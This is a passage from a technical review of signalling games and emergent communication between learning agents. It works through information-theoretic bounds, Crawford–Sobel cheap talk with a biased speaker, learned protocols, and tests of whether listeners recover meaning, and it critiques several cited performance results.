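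The printed upper bound also mistakenly rounds −log₂ p(z|c) down. It should round up, because a codeword's length is a whole number. With probabilities of ¾ and ¼, the printed upper bound is 0.5 bits, which is below the lower bound of 0.81. Rounding up gives 1.25 bits, and in general the corrected bound is less than H(Z|C) + 1.

A system may not reach its lower bound, so comparing lower bounds does not settle which system sends fewer bits. The saving is certain if H(Z|C) + 1 is no more than the conventional system's lower bound, which is easily true in the example with 64 objects, where 2 bits replace 6. But a conventional compressor with the same context and the same list of equivalent states would have the same lower bound, so the theorem measures the value of that knowledge, not of any particular way of learning a code. Thomas and Saad report a 23% reduction in average length compared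 with a rival system that also reasons about meaning.

### All or nothing

When signals are free, the soft version of alternating optimisation often fails to balance the information sent against the listener's surprisal, although the understanding weight λ is meant to set that balance. Zaslavsky and colleagues prove that the best protocol changes abruptly at λ = 1.

The proof is short. For any speaker, the listener with the lowest average surprisal is the one who follows Bayes' rule, and that surprisal is H(Z|U). The objective is then

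I(Z;U) + λH(Z|U) = λH(Z) + (1 − λ) I(Z;U)

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the protocol. If λ is below 1, every bit sent raises the total, so it is best to send nothing. If λ is above 1, every bit lowers it, so it is best to send as much as possible. With four equally likely states, the totals are:

| Protocol | Bits sent | Surprisal | Total | λ = ½ | λ = 1 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
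| Silence | 0 | 2 | 2λ | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Two signals, two states each | 1 | 1 | 1 + λ | 1.5 | 2 | 3 |
| Four signals | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The two-signal protocol is never the only best one. A designer who lowers λ gradually to simplify the code step by step would see no change in the best protocol until λ reaches 1, and would then lose the whole code.

Theorem 1 in Thomas and Saad has the same threshold, and its proof follows the same steps. But their speaker weights the bits about each state by that state's semantic information S(z|c), and the proof replaces the weighted total with the unweighted mutual information. If every state has the same semantic information S, the objective is SI(Z;U) + λH(Z|U), so the threshold is λ = S, not λ = 1.

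If the semantic information differs between states, a partial code can do better than both silence and the full code. Suppose again that land and sea are equally likely, with semantic information of 1 and 4, and let λ = 2. Silence has a total of 2 and the full code has 2.5. A sexton who always shows one lantern for land, but shows two for only 30% of attacks by sea, has a total of about 1.987. The improvement over silence is tiny, but it contradicts the theorem, under which the full code should be best at any λ above 1.

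In the plain version, there are three ways to get something between silence and a full code:

- **A small vocabulary.** With four states and only two signals, the speaker can send at most 1 bit, so a code with two states per signal is best whenever λ is above 1.
- **Unequal signal costs.** Suppose two of four signals are free and the other two cost 1 bit each. Silence is best when λ is below 1, the two free signals are best when it is between 1 and 2, and the full code is best above 2. Zaslavsky and colleagues note that costs can create several thresholds like this.
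- **Graded errors.** Surprisal treats a near miss like any other mistake. If the listener's loss is the squared distance instead, as it is for Voronoi languages, each extra signal reduces the loss by less than the one before. For a state spread evenly between 0 and 1, and signals that cover equal intervals, one signal is best when the loss has a weight of 10, two when it is 30, and three when it is 80.

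A limit on surprisal can also select an intermediate protocol. With four states and a limit of 1 bit, the speaker needs to send only 1 bit, which the two-signal code does. A designer who tries a series of fixed weights may miss this code, because it scores the same as all the others at λ = 1 and worse than one of the extremes at every other weight.

The threshold determines which protocol is best, but the players may end up with a different one. When signals carry no penalty, silence is a fixed point of the updates at every λ, so players who start with no bias towards any code stay there even above the threshold.

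Players who already share a language may still convey some information below the threshold, because their words may not let them avoid it. Zaslavsky and colleagues ran the updates with words that each applied to some pictures but not others. With λ below 1, the speaker conveyed less as the updates went on but still conveyed some information at the end, because every permitted word ruled out at least one picture.

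### What trained agents send

Neural players trained only for success are not penalised for sending extra information, so they might send everything they see, particularly if the vocabulary is large enough. Kharitonov and colleagues tested this with a guessing game in which the speaker sees a random eight-digit binary number. The listener sees some of the digits and has to name the whole number. If the listener lacks three digits, the speaker needs to send at least 3 bits but could send up to 8.

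The researchers used three training methods, including the policy gradient and the Gumbel-softmax relaxation, and analysed the runs with accuracy above 99%. In those runs, the entropy of the messages stayed close to the minimum the task required and rose with each additional digit the listener lacked. Results were similar with vocabularies of 256, 1,024 and 4,096 signals. In a second game, the players sorted pictures of two-digit numbers into between 2 and 100 classes. The messages again carried little more information than the class, although the vocabulary allowed up to 10 bits.

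In the runs that Kharitonov and colleagues followed through training, message entropy that started above the floor generally fell towards it, and entropy that started below rose. The messages were therefore not simple merely because the speaker started with a simple code and stopped when it worked. They suggest that a richer code is harder for two players to keep coordinated. Lower temperatures in the relaxation, which make the signals used in training more like the discrete ones used afterwards, brought the entropy closer to the floor.

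The floor was easier to reach because the same digits were missing throughout a run, so the speaker could learn what the listener lacked. The results also include only successful runs, and only about 20% of the policy gradient runs succeeded. When the listener saw all eight digits, the pressure disappeared. The floor was then 0 bits, but the speaker still sent varied messages. Shuffling them made almost no difference to accuracy, so the listener was ignoring them.

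Messages can have low entropy and still be long, because entropy measures how short they could be on average after the best recoding, not how long they are. Rahma Chaabouni and colleagues found in 2019 that neural speakers that could choose the length of their messages used the longest ones for the most frequent inputs, the opposite of an efficient code. Long messages were easier for the listener to tell apart, and training didn't penalize length. Adding a length penalty led the speakers to use shorter messages for more frequent inputs. An engineer can also recode the messages after training, giving the most frequent ones the shortest codewords.

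Zhang (2024), in *A Combinatorial Approach to Neural Emergent Communication*, measured the minimum number of symbols a speaker needs to describe a target image so that a listener can find it among other images. "Triangle" is enough if there is only one triangle, but a red triangle among blue triangles and red circles takes two words. Zhang argues that one or two symbols are enough in most games with real photographs, because few of the other images resemble the target. This would explain why longer messages brought little improvement in earlier experiments.

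Zhang then built artificial games in which the shortest sufficient description had two or three symbols. Allowing more symbols than this minimum usually still raised accuracy, which Zhang attributes to the models' tendency to provide more than the minimum. The speaker's lack of context may be a better explanation. In this game the speaker sees only the target, while the minimum depends on the other images, so a speaker who doesn't know which features will single out the target has to mention more of them.

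A protocol that transmits little more information than the task requires may also be simple in a way the designer didn't want. Kharitonov and colleagues cite an experiment by Diane Bouchacourt and Marco Baroni in which agents had to tell apart pairs of photographs from about 500 categories, such as cats and dogs. Naming the category would take about 9 bits. The agents instead learned to signal low-level properties of the images. These signals were enough for the task but would be useless for almost any other.

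One remedy, which Mycal Tucker and colleagues proposed in 2022, is to train with an objective that has three parts: success in the task, how accurately the listener can reconstruct what the speaker has in mind, and a penalty on the information in the signal. The last two come from the information bottleneck, a method for compressing data while keeping what is relevant. The reconstruction error is a squared distance, so errors are graded and the objective allows intermediate codes.

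In *Bridging semantics and pragmatics in information-theoretic emergent communication*, Gualdoni, Tucker and colleagues (2024) trained 270 pairs of agents with different weights on the three parts. Both agents saw two objects from the same photograph, and the speaker had to indicate one of them. The researchers then compared the agents' vocabulary with the names that English speakers had given to the objects, about 400 in all, using a mismatch score that is 0 if the two systems group objects identically and 1 if they are unrelated.

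| Weight in training | Right object chosen | Difference from English vocabulary size | Mismatch with English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task success only | 95% | 559 words | 0.84 |
| Reconstruction only | 83% | 1,687 words | 0.60 |
| Low information only | 58% | 381 words | 0.99 |
| Success 0.005, reconstruction 0.98, low information 0.015 | 72% | 22 words | 0.55 |

The mixture in the last row came closest to English. Its small penalty on information mattered, because agents trained for reconstruction alone used more than 1,500 words.

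Since both agents saw the two objects, the speaker needed to send only 1 bit per round to identify the right one. English names for the objects carry about 5 bits, most of which this listener didn't need. The extra information makes the words usable by a listener who cannot see the other object, but the agents whose naming came closest to English chose the right object 23 percentage points less often than those trained for success alone. For two devices that will only do one job together, training for success alone is the better choice. English-like naming makes more sense if the task may change or if people have to understand the signals.

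## When the speaker and the listener want different things

Most of the protocols so far relied on the players having a common interest. A designer can check for this by putting both players' payoffs on the same scale, then subtracting the listener's from the speaker's for every combination of state, signal and act.

- If the difference depends only on the state, the interests coincide, because neither player can change the state.
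- If it depends on the signal, the players disagree about how much effort communication is worth.
- If it depends on the act, the speaker may gain by misleading the listener.

Suppose only the sexton pays for a second lantern. The difference between his objective and the riders' then depends on the signal. He will sometimes skip the second lantern to save money when the riders would have wanted it, but he doesn't want to deceive them. Thomas and Saad give their players different objectives and also build in this disagreement, because the signal cost κ(u) appears only in the speaker's problem.

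Communication is harder when the speaker and the listener disagree about which act the listener should take. *Signaling Games in Multiple Dimensions* (Kazıklı, Gezici and Yüksel, 2021) mentions mobile users who misreport their channel conditions to a base station for their own benefit.

### Crawford and Sobel's game

The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much a biased speaker can communicate. Suppose a phone needs a share z of a base station's capacity, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. It sends a signal, and the station grants a share a. The station wants to grant exactly what the phone needs, but the phone wants b more:

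station's loss = (a − z)²

phone's loss = (a − z − b)²

Economists call this cheap talk, because signals cost nothing and commit nobody to anything.

Let the bias b be 0.05. If the station took every report literally, a phone that needed 0.50 would report 0.55. If the station subtracted 0.05 from every report, the phone would add 0.10 instead. Complete honesty is therefore not an equilibrium. Crawford and Sobel show that the speaker instead divides the range into intervals and reports, in effect, only which interval contains the state. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in their *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel*, found incorrect statements in the proof that such equilibria exist and repaired it. The theorem itself was correct.)

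Call the boundaries t₀ = 0, t₁, …, tₙ = 1. The station's best reply to each signal is the midpoint of its interval. At a boundary tᵢ the phone must be indifferent between the two neighbouring signals, so the grant it would like, tᵢ + b, lies halfway between the two midpoints:

tᵢ + b = ½ × [(tᵢ₋₁ + tᵢ)/2 + (tᵢ + tᵢ₊₁)/2]

Multiplying by 4 and rearranging gives

tᵢ₊₁ − tᵢ = (tᵢ − tᵢ₋₁) + 4b

Each interval is 4b longer than the one before. Over n intervals the extra lengths add up to 2bn(n − 1), which must be less than 1 to leave room for the first interval. With b = 0.05, three intervals use up 0.6. The three intervals share the remaining 0.4 equally, so the first is about 0.13 long. Four intervals would need 1.2, which is impossible.

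| Intervals | Boundaries | Station grants | Station's average loss | Phone's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 0.50 | 0.0833 | 0.0858 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.20 or 0.70 | 0.0233 | 0.0258 |
| 3 | 0.13 and 0.47 | 0.07, 0.30 or 0.73 | 0.0159 | 0.0184 |

All three protocols are equilibria, and both players prefer the one with three intervals. A larger vocabulary doesn't help, because even a phone with 100 signals can convey at most three different meanings. The vaguest of these meanings covers the phones that need the most.

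In general, n intervals are possible only if the bias b is below 1/[2n(n − 1)]. This limit is ¼ for two intervals and 1/12 for three, so only pooling is possible when the bias is ¼ or more. Suppose the bias is 0.3 and the players start with two signals and a threshold of ½, then take turns playing best replies. The phone moves the threshold to 0.20 and then to 0.05. In the third round the threshold would have to go below 0, so the phone sends the "high" signal whatever it needs.

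The number of intervals is limited partly because the range of states is bounded. *Signaling Games for Log-Concave Distributions* (2020) covers states with no upper or lower bound, such as a normally distributed measurement. If the logarithm of the density is concave, each finite number of intervals has exactly one equilibrium. If it is strictly concave, players who take turns choosing their best reply converge to that equilibrium, even though their objectives differ.

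The phone's incentive to exaggerate increases its own loss. The station's grants are right on average, so the phone's average loss is always the station's loss plus b². A phone that could commit to a code in advance would therefore choose complete honesty, and its loss would fall from 0.0184 to 0.0025. Kazıklı and colleagues note that commitment also leads to full revelation in several dimensions. An engineer can impose commitment by fixing the speaker's code before the listener learns to read it.

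### Several dimensions

In *Distorted Voronoi Languages*, Förster and Riedel (2011) add a biased speaker to the Voronoi languages of Jäger and colleagues. The bias b is now a vector, and the speaker sends the signal whose prototype is nearest to z + b rather than to z. The listener still chooses the best estimate for each cell. They prove that the strict equilibria are exactly the distorted languages that use every signal, and that such languages exist whenever the bias is small enough. With two signals on the line from 0 to 1, the boundary moves from ½ to ½ − 2b, which gives the 0.40 in the table.

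On a square, a large bias in one dimension can be harmless. Suppose the phone needs capacity for both uploads and downloads, and its two signals report only whether it needs a lot of upload capacity or a little. The station grants the same download capacity after either signal, so a phone biased toward more download capacity can't get it by switching signals. Only the upload bias has to stay below ¼.

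Kazıklı and colleagues found a condition that any two of the listener's acts, a₁ and a₂, must meet in equilibrium:

2|(a₂ − a₁)·b| < ‖a₂ − a₁‖²

If the state is exactly a₁, the mean of the first signal's cell, the speaker wants the act a₁ + b. This act must be nearer to a₁ than to a₂, or the speaker would send the other signal. Comparing the two squared distances gives the condition, and repeating the argument with the acts swapped gives the absolute value. In one dimension, acts must therefore be more than 2|b| apart. In two or more dimensions, acts can be arbitrarily close together if the line between them is perpendicular to the bias.

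This allows precise communication despite a large bias. Suppose the upload and download needs are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and the phone wants 0.3 more of each. Only pooling would be possible if the phone had to report either need by itself, but it can honestly report the difference between them. If its download need is 0.4 higher, the station grants 0.3 for uploads and 0.7 for downloads. Misreporting the difference would raise one grant and lower the other by the same amount, which doesn't help a phone that wants equally more of both. The report cuts the station's average loss from 1/6 to 1/12.

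The table shows when a speaker can reveal one such combination completely, if the two components are independent and have the same distribution.

| Bias in the two components | Distribution required | What the speaker can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Zero in one of them | Any | The unbiased component |
| Equal and opposite | Any | The sum |
| Equal | Symmetric | The difference |
| Nonzero and of different sizes | Gaussian | A weighted combination |

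With n independent Gaussian readings from the same distribution, the speaker can reveal n − 1 dimensions completely, whatever the bias. If the bias is the same in every reading, the remaining dimension is the average. A designer who distrusts a sensor's overall level can therefore still use the differences between its readings.

### What learning algorithms reach

Learners don't calculate boundaries, so they might never reach these equilibria. In *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, Condorelli and Furlan (2023) had two independent learners play a game with six equally likely states between 0 and 1, six signals and 11 acts. Each learner kept a running estimate of the reward for every option in every situation. It chose options with higher estimates more often and explored less over time. The researchers ran 1,000 simulations at each of 101 levels of bias from 0 to 0.5.

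The thresholds change when there are only six states. The states are 0.2 apart, so complete honesty is an equilibrium as long as the bias is below 0.1. As the bias grows, the last informative code to disappear is the one that separates state 0 from the other five. Under that code, the listener's acts are 0 and 0.6, and a speaker in state 0 prefers the honest signal only if the bias is below 0.3.

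Every run converged, and most reached a Nash equilibrium. With a bias between 0.1 and 0.3, the learners found either the best equilibrium or the second best. They did less well at lower biases. By about 0.05, where honesty was still an equilibrium, they had already dropped to the code that is best just above 0.1. Exploring for longer brought them closer to the best equilibrium.

In one variation, where low states were more likely than high ones, the listener earned less than it would have by ignoring the signals, and the speaker earned more than it would have under pooling. Condorelli and Furlan have no convincing explanation, though they suspect that the listener sometimes had several equally good acts. A designer should compare what the listener earns under a learned protocol with what it would earn by ignoring the signals.

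*The Algorithmic Advantage* (Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen, 2026) keeps a learning speaker but pairs it with a listener that always knows the speaker's current strategy and replies optimally. With 21 states and no bias, every run achieved at least 98% of the possible gain from communication, even when the signals initially meant nothing, but none achieved all of it. Because the speaker sometimes explores at random, the listener chooses acts closer to the middle. The speaker learns to exaggerate in response, and states near the two ends start to share signals.

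Calvano and colleagues prove that learning cannot settle at any equilibrium if the bias is more than half the distance between neighbouring states (0.025 here). In 1,000 simulations at each of two biases, 0.1 and 0.2, the code kept cycling. The highest states shared signals. Below them, the speaker in each state learned to use the signal of a higher state, until the lowest signal was almost unused. The listener then treated that signal as uninformative and chose an act near the middle, so the speaker began to use it in middling states, and the cycle continued.

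This cycle keeps the listener well informed, unlike the cycle of the double agent's lantern swapping. Both players did better on average than in the best equilibrium of Crawford and Sobel's game. The result depends on the listener keeping up with every change. Calvano and colleagues conjecture that a slower listener would get less information and that communication might even collapse. Condorelli and Furlan's experiment, where neither learner knows the other's strategy, is a better guide to devices that learn from reward alone.

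The two studies also lead to conflicting advice about exploration. Calvano and colleagues found that reducing exploration very slowly nearly always led to complete honesty when there was no bias, but eventually lowered the speaker's payoff when there was a bias. Someone unsure whether two devices have a conflict of interest should therefore test more than one schedule for reducing exploration.

### How hard it is to find a good equilibrium

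The uniform game has a formula for its equilibria because the states lie on a line and the bias is constant. *Algorithmic Cheap Talk* (Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues, 2024) studies games with finitely many states and acts and any payoffs. Finding an equilibrium in these games is trivial because pooling is always one. Finding the best equilibrium for the speaker, or for the two players together, is NP-hard, which means that a fast method would also solve many other problems that have no known fast method. Even deciding whether the speaker can do better than under pooling is NP-hard, as is deciding whether the listener can.

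The hardness result also covers approximate answers, but only very accurate ones. With payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, no fast method can always get within 1/113,792 of the speaker's best payoff, unless every problem in that family has a fast method. The proof does not settle whether a fast method could always get within 0.01.

The speaker's best equilibrium is easy to find in several cases. Babichenko and colleagues give fast algorithms for when the number of states is fixed or the listener has only two acts, and earlier work covers speakers whose payoff doesn't depend on the state. If the speaker can commit to a code, a linear program finds the best one. The speaker never needs more signals than there are states to reach its best equilibrium payoff, which limits the search.

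### What a designer can do

If the designer sets both rewards, the simplest remedy is to align them. In the phone example, it is enough to subtract 2ba from the phone's payoff, a charge of 0.1 per unit of capacity when b = 0.05:

−(a − z − b)² − 2ba = −(a − z)² − 2bz − b²

The first term on the right is the station's own payoff, and the phone cannot influence the other two, so honesty is an equilibrium. The designer has to know the bias, but even a rough estimate helps. If the charge is based on a bias of 0.04 when the true bias is 0.05, the remaining bias is 0.01. This makes seven intervals possible and reduces the station's average loss from 0.0159 to 0.0033.

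When the phones belong to somebody else, the charge has to be a real payment, and it should go to someone who can use it. *On Cheap Talk and Burned Money* (Kartik, 2005) discusses speakers who can deliberately waste money when they send a signal, which can add equilibria to the cheap-talk game. To make every report honest by burning money, the phone would have to burn 0.1 times the need it reports. Its average loss, including the burned money, would be 0.0525, almost three times its loss with three intervals and no payments.

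If the players disagree only about effort, they can share the burden. Suppose showing the second lantern lowers the sexton's payoff by 1.5, because it may get him arrested. A correct warning of an attack by sea is worth 1 to him and 1 to the riders, so he stays quiet although the warning is worth 2 in total. If the riders bear half of the loss, he loses 0.75 and gains 1, so he sends the warning. If he and the riders each lost the full 1.5, their payoffs would be identical, but he would still stay quiet.

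The remaining choice is to accept a coarser protocol and limit the vocabulary to the signals it uses. With a bias of 0.05, the phone needs only three signals, which carry about 1.4 bits per report. Condorelli and Furlan found that learners given fewer signals behaved much as before, but less erratically, as long as they had enough signals for the equilibrium they would otherwise have reached. With three signals, the station's typical error is about 0.13 of its capacity, compared with 0.29 if it ignored the phone.

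## Testing whether the listener recovers the meaning

A protocol can stop changing even though the listener doesn't recover the meaning. The players may have settled at a poor equilibrium, or they may succeed for reasons unrelated to the signal. No single test rules out every failure, so an engineer has to combine several.

### Does the signal make a difference?

The obvious test is to compare the listener's success rate with what it could achieve without any message. Suppose the troops come by land four times in five. Riders who ignore the lanterns and always defend the road are right 80% of the time. If riders who use the lanterns are right 85% of the time, the lanterns have added only five percentage points, even though 85% is much better than a coin toss.

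The listener in this comparison should be one that learned the task without signals. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, warn against switching off the channel after training, because neural networks can fail on unfamiliar input even if the missing messages contained nothing useful. Giving the listener signals from other rounds keeps the input familiar, but it can exaggerate the signals' benefit. When the lanterns are scrambled this way, riders who trust a perfect code are right only 68% of the time, which makes the code's benefit look like 32 percentage points. Compared with riders who learned without signals, the benefit is 20 points.

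Beating the baseline shows that the signal helps, but not what it conveys. To test whether it conveys the relevant meaning, we can measure the mutual information between the two, I(φ(Z);U). If the riders need the route and the sexton reports only the numbers, the signal carries a full bit about the state but no information about the route.

Estimates of how much information signals carry are often too high when samples are small. If 100 states each occur once and the speaker happens to send a different random signal each time, the estimate is 6.6 bits, although the signals mean nothing. Shuffling the signals among the states and recalculating shows how much of an estimate is due to chance. Klamra, Keur and Alhama (2025), in *Noise May Drown Out Words but Foster Compositionality*, reduce the problem by using the speaker's own probabilities instead of relying only on counts.

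Even an informative signal may have no effect on the listener. Lowe and colleagues trained pairs of agents on games in which both see a table of payoffs, exchange messages and then act at the same time. The payoffs changed at random in each round, and the agents' interests only partly overlapped. The messages seemed to announce what each agent would do next. But when the researchers replaced every message with a random one before it arrived, the link between an agent's original message and its action was about as strong as before (0.198 compared with 0.202 in the smallest games). The link arose because each agent used the same network to choose its messages and its actions, and it fell to 0.028 when the networks were separate.

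A more direct test is to change the signal, keep everything else the same, and see whether the listener acts differently. Lowe and colleagues call their measure of this the causal influence of communication. In the notation used here, it is the average over situations o of

Σ_u p(u) Σ_a p(a|u,o) log₂ [p(a|u,o) / p(a|o)]

Here a is the listener's act, o is everything else the listener sees, and p(a|o) is the probability of the act averaged over the signals. Riders who follow two equally frequent signals score 1 bit, while riders who ignore them score 0. Changing the message made almost no difference 89% of the time in the smallest of Lowe and colleagues' games and 99.9% of the time in the largest.

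We have to run this test separately in each context. Suppose the sexton uses the untidy version of the two-lantern code, in which one lantern means "few" when the river is closed and "many" when the road is closed. Across all weather, riders who see one lantern prepare for many troops as often as riders who see two, so their preparations seem unrelated to the lanterns. But within each kind of weather, the lanterns determine what the riders do. We can test whether the riders use the context by changing the weather while keeping the lanterns the same.

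The survey *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) treats a high causal influence as sufficient for communication, but it isn't sufficient for understanding. Riders who reverse the meanings of a perfect code respond to every signal and are always wrong.

### Right answers with the wrong meaning

Success can also mislead when the task is easier than recovering the meaning. Researchers often train agents on a discrimination task, in which the listener picks the target from a set of candidates. In a reconstruction task, the listener must reproduce the target as closely as possible from the signal alone. *Semantics and Spatiality of Emergent Communication* (Ben Zion, Carmeli et al., 2024) proves that a protocol can be optimal for discrimination even if the inputs that share a signal are unrelated. Under mild assumptions, such a protocol cannot be optimal for reconstruction.

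Suppose the state is a temperature of 0, 10, 20 or 30 degrees, all equally likely, and the speaker has two signals. In the discrimination task, the listener sees the target and one other temperature, drawn independently.

| First signal | Second signal | Target picked correctly | Mean squared error of reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 10 | 20 or 30 | 75% | 25 |
| 0 or 20 | 10 or 30 | 75% | 100 |
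| 0 or 30 | 10 or 20 | 75% | 125 |
| No signal | No signal | 50% | 125 |

All three codes are equally good for discrimination, but with the third, the listener's best estimate is 15 degrees after either signal, so the signals don't help with reconstruction. *Effects of noise on the grammar of languages* (Bauch, 2024) gives a continuous version of this code, in which the speaker reports only whether the state is near the middle of its range, and the signal changes the listener's beliefs without changing its action.

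The proof for discrimination starts by giving the speaker the best possible listener. With two candidates, the loss is then proportional to

Σ_u p(u)²

The probability that the other candidate has the same signal as the target depends only on how often the speaker uses each signal, not on which states each signal covers. It is lowest when all signals are equally frequent. Ben Zion and colleagues show that equal frequencies are also optimal with more candidates. A speaker who assigns signals to states at random can therefore be optimal.

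For reconstruction, the loss with the best possible listener is

Σ_u p(u) Var(Z|u)

Ben Zion and colleagues call a protocol semantically consistent if the states that share a signal have a smaller spread, on average, than all the states together. The best protocol has the smallest average spread, so it must be consistent if any available protocol is.

These proofs assume that the listener can use any rule, that the other candidates are drawn independently, and that ordinary distance reflects differences in meaning. Choosing the other candidates differently changes the result. If they always have a different label from the target, such as a different digit, the best protocol tends to group inputs by label. If they always share the target's label, the speaker has to distinguish inputs with the same label, and the messages may convey little about the label.

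Ben Zion and colleagues tested their theory on Shapes, pictures that each show one object, and MNIST, pictures of handwritten digits. The speaker sent messages of four symbols from a vocabulary of ten. The researchers measured discrimination with 41 candidates, treating the listener's reconstruction as a choice of the candidate nearest to it. They also compared the spread of the pictures that shared a message with the spread in random groups of the same sizes.

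| Pictures and training task | Target picked correctly | Spread compared with random grouping |
|---|---|---|
| Shapes, reconstruction | 32% | 48% lower |
| Shapes, discrimination | 62% | 18% lower |
| MNIST, reconstruction | 88% | 64% lower |
| MNIST, discrimination | 79% | 31% lower |
| MNIST, discrimination between different digits | 87% | 24% lower |

On Shapes, the agents trained for discrimination picked the target about twice as often as those trained for reconstruction, but their messages grouped similar pictures much less well. On MNIST, the messages learned through reconstruction identified the digit almost perfectly, although the agents had never seen the labels.

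Discrimination still produced better groupings than chance, so training doesn't necessarily lead to the arbitrary codes that the theorem allows. The agents also used fewer messages than the theory predicts. On MNIST, agents trained for ordinary discrimination used about 400 different messages, compared with about 2,500 for reconstruction, even though discrimination rewards variety.

Testing by distance works only if the distance reflects what matters to the listener. Thomas and Saad add up the squared differences between the conclusions that follow from the true state and those from the reconstruction. Their measure of semantic reliability is the probability that this total stays below a threshold δ. They point out that a sentence about vehicles travelling at less than 50 km/h can have many misspelled words and still be clear. But changing 50 to 80 alters a single character and gives the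 listener the wrong speed limit. A reliability figure therefore depends on which conclusions the designer checks and how much error δ allows.

### New states, contexts and partners

Agents can memorise a code for the states they meet in training. Klamra and colleagues tested for this with 503 concepts described by lists of attributes, keeping 101 of them out of training. The listener picked the target from five candidates, and its success rate was about ten percentage points lower for the new concepts. In a second experiment with pictures of coloured shapes, they held back 12 of the 48 combinations of shape and colour and found no such drop.

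A code may also work only in easy contexts. In *Implicit Repair with Reinforcement Learning in Emergent Communication*, Vital, Sardinha and Melo (2025) trained agents to pick out photographs using messages of ten symbols. Agents trained with 16 candidates found the target 67% of the time among 1,024 new photographs, but only 39% of the time among 4,096. Agents trained with 1,024 candidates scored 99% and 97%. Choosing from 16 candidates takes 4 bits, so the speaker can do well in training without learning many of the finer distinctions that harder contexts require.

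Success on unseen states doesn't prove that the signals describe anything a person would recognise. Ben Zion and colleagues point out that Bouchacourt and Baroni's agents, which signalled low-level properties of photographs, also did extremely well on images of random noise. Testing with meaningless inputs is therefore a useful check.

Another test is to pair a speaker from one training run with a listener from another. If there are n equally likely states and each run settles on one of the perfect codes at random, such pairs succeed on average 1/n of the time, which is no better than guessing. Mixed pairs can therefore fail even when both codes are perfect. To find out why a pair failed, an engineer can keep the speaker fixed and train a new listener on its signals. If the new listener learns to recover the meaning, the signals contain it, and the original pair failed only because their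 conventions differed.

### How noise changes the best protocol

The protocol must also work on the channel where the devices will use it. Bauch adds errors to the Voronoi languages of Jäger and colleagues. Suppose the state lies between 0 and 1, there are two signals, and each signal arrives as the other with probability p. The speaker should still divide the range at ½, but the listener's best estimates move towards the middle:

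½ − ¼(1 − 2p) and ½ + ¼(1 − 2p)

With p = 0.1, the listener's best estimates are 0.3 and 0.7, and the average loss is 0.0433. A listener who keeps the noise-free estimates of 0.25 and 0.75 has an average loss of 0.0458. If p is above ¼, that listener would do better to ignore the signals and always guess ½.

With noise, signals are also no longer interchangeable. Suppose the state is a point in a unit square, the speaker reports which quarter it is in, and each signal is two letters, each either A or B. Noise changes each letter to the other with probability 0.1.

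| Bottom left | Top left | Bottom right | Top right | Loss without noise | Loss with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA | AB | BA | BB | 0.042 | 0.087 |
| AA | AB | BB | BA | 0.042 | 0.101 |

In the first code, a single wrong letter always points to a neighbouring quarter, while in the second it can point to the opposite corner. Both codes are equilibria, so players can get stuck with the worse one. Bauch finds that the best protocols give the states that are furthest apart the signals that are hardest to confuse. As noise increases, the speaker uses signals for average states less.

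These results assume common interest. When interests differ, noise can improve communication, as Bauch notes, citing a 2007 study by Andreas Blume and colleagues.

### Can agents learn to guard against noise?

People can repair a misunderstanding by asking a question, or prevent one by including more information than necessary. Vital and colleagues call the second approach implicit repair and tested whether agents would learn it. During training, their channel masked each of the ten symbols in a message with a fixed probability. The listener could see which symbols were missing, but the speaker learned only whether the listener had picked the right photograph. The table shows the success rates with 4,096 candidates, averaged over ten runs.

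| Channel in training | Tested without masking | Tested with each symbol masked half the time |
|---|---|---|
| No masking | 97% | 6% |
| Each symbol masked half the time | 97% | 68% |

The agents trained with masking succeeded around 75% of the time when their messages lost five symbols, about as often as the other agents did when theirs lost one. This training didn't protect them when Vital and colleagues disturbed the photographs instead of the messages, and both groups then found the target about half the time.

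Masking is also less harmful than undetected errors. A channel that masks a binary signal half the time still transmits half the information on average, while one that flips the signal half the time transmits none. At a rate of 0.1, masking leaves 0.9 bits and flipping leaves 0.53. A protocol that works with many symbols missing may therefore fail when far fewer are wrong.

Vital and colleagues conclude that their speakers learned to send redundant information. Klamra and colleagues question this explanation. They trained agents on channels that either masked symbols or deleted them without a trace, at rates of up to 30%, and calculated redundancy as

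1 − H(U)/H_max(U)

H_max(U) is the highest entropy possible for messages of the same lengths. Noise usually lowered the redundancy of the speaker's messages or left it unchanged. In some settings, noise instead led speakers to use more similar messages for more similar objects. Klamra and colleagues suggest that this could make a protocol robust, because a listener who hears only "red" or "hat" from "red hat" still knows something about the target.

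The two findings are compatible. Vital and colleagues' messages can carry about 43 bits, while picking one photograph from 4,096 takes only 12. Even the speakers trained without noise had plenty of unused capacity, so those trained with noise didn't need more redundancy overall. They could instead arrange the information so that almost any half of the message was enough to identify the photograph.

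### Thomas and Saad's performance results

Thomas and Saad combine the signalling game with a generative flow network, a neural network that builds a graph of causes and effects one link at a time. The speaker uses the network to describe an event, and the listener uses it to draw conclusions from the description.

Two of the four main results come from questions about pictures of coloured shapes. The baseline was a 2022 scheme by Xiao and colleagues that learns to encode, decode and reason through reinforcement learning. The other two results come from simulated measurements by five devices, with randomly generated causal links between them. The listener had to work out whether any two neighbouring devices had a combined energy above a threshold.

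| Reported result | Baseline | Task |
|---|---|---|
| 63% higher semantic reliability | The scheme by Xiao and colleagues | Questions about pictures, at difficulty level 3 |
| 23% shorter representations | The scheme by Xiao and colleagues | Questions about pictures |
| Almost 95% lower semantic error when 10% of bits are flipped | Earlier semantic schemes | Yes-or-no question about five devices |
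| 1,000 times fewer bits for a given error rate | A conventional neural system that reconstructs the measurements | Yes-or-no question about five devices |

The 63% figure depends as much on the rival's reliability as on the new system's. If it is a relative increase, the rival's reliability was at most 61%, since the new system's can't exceed 100%. Thomas and Saad attribute the gain to both the game and the causal reasoning, but the comparison can't show how much each contributed. Measuring that would require four versions of the system trained on the same data: one with both components, one with neither, and one with each alone. The same applies to the 23% reduction.

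They come closest to testing the game alone when they compare their protocol with the scheme of Seo and colleagues. Their protocol was 75% more reliable after a similar number of iterations, but their method also converged faster, so some of this difference may come from stopping the slower method too early.

The thousandfold saving comes more from the choice of task than from either component. A fairer baseline would also be given the question and send only the answer.

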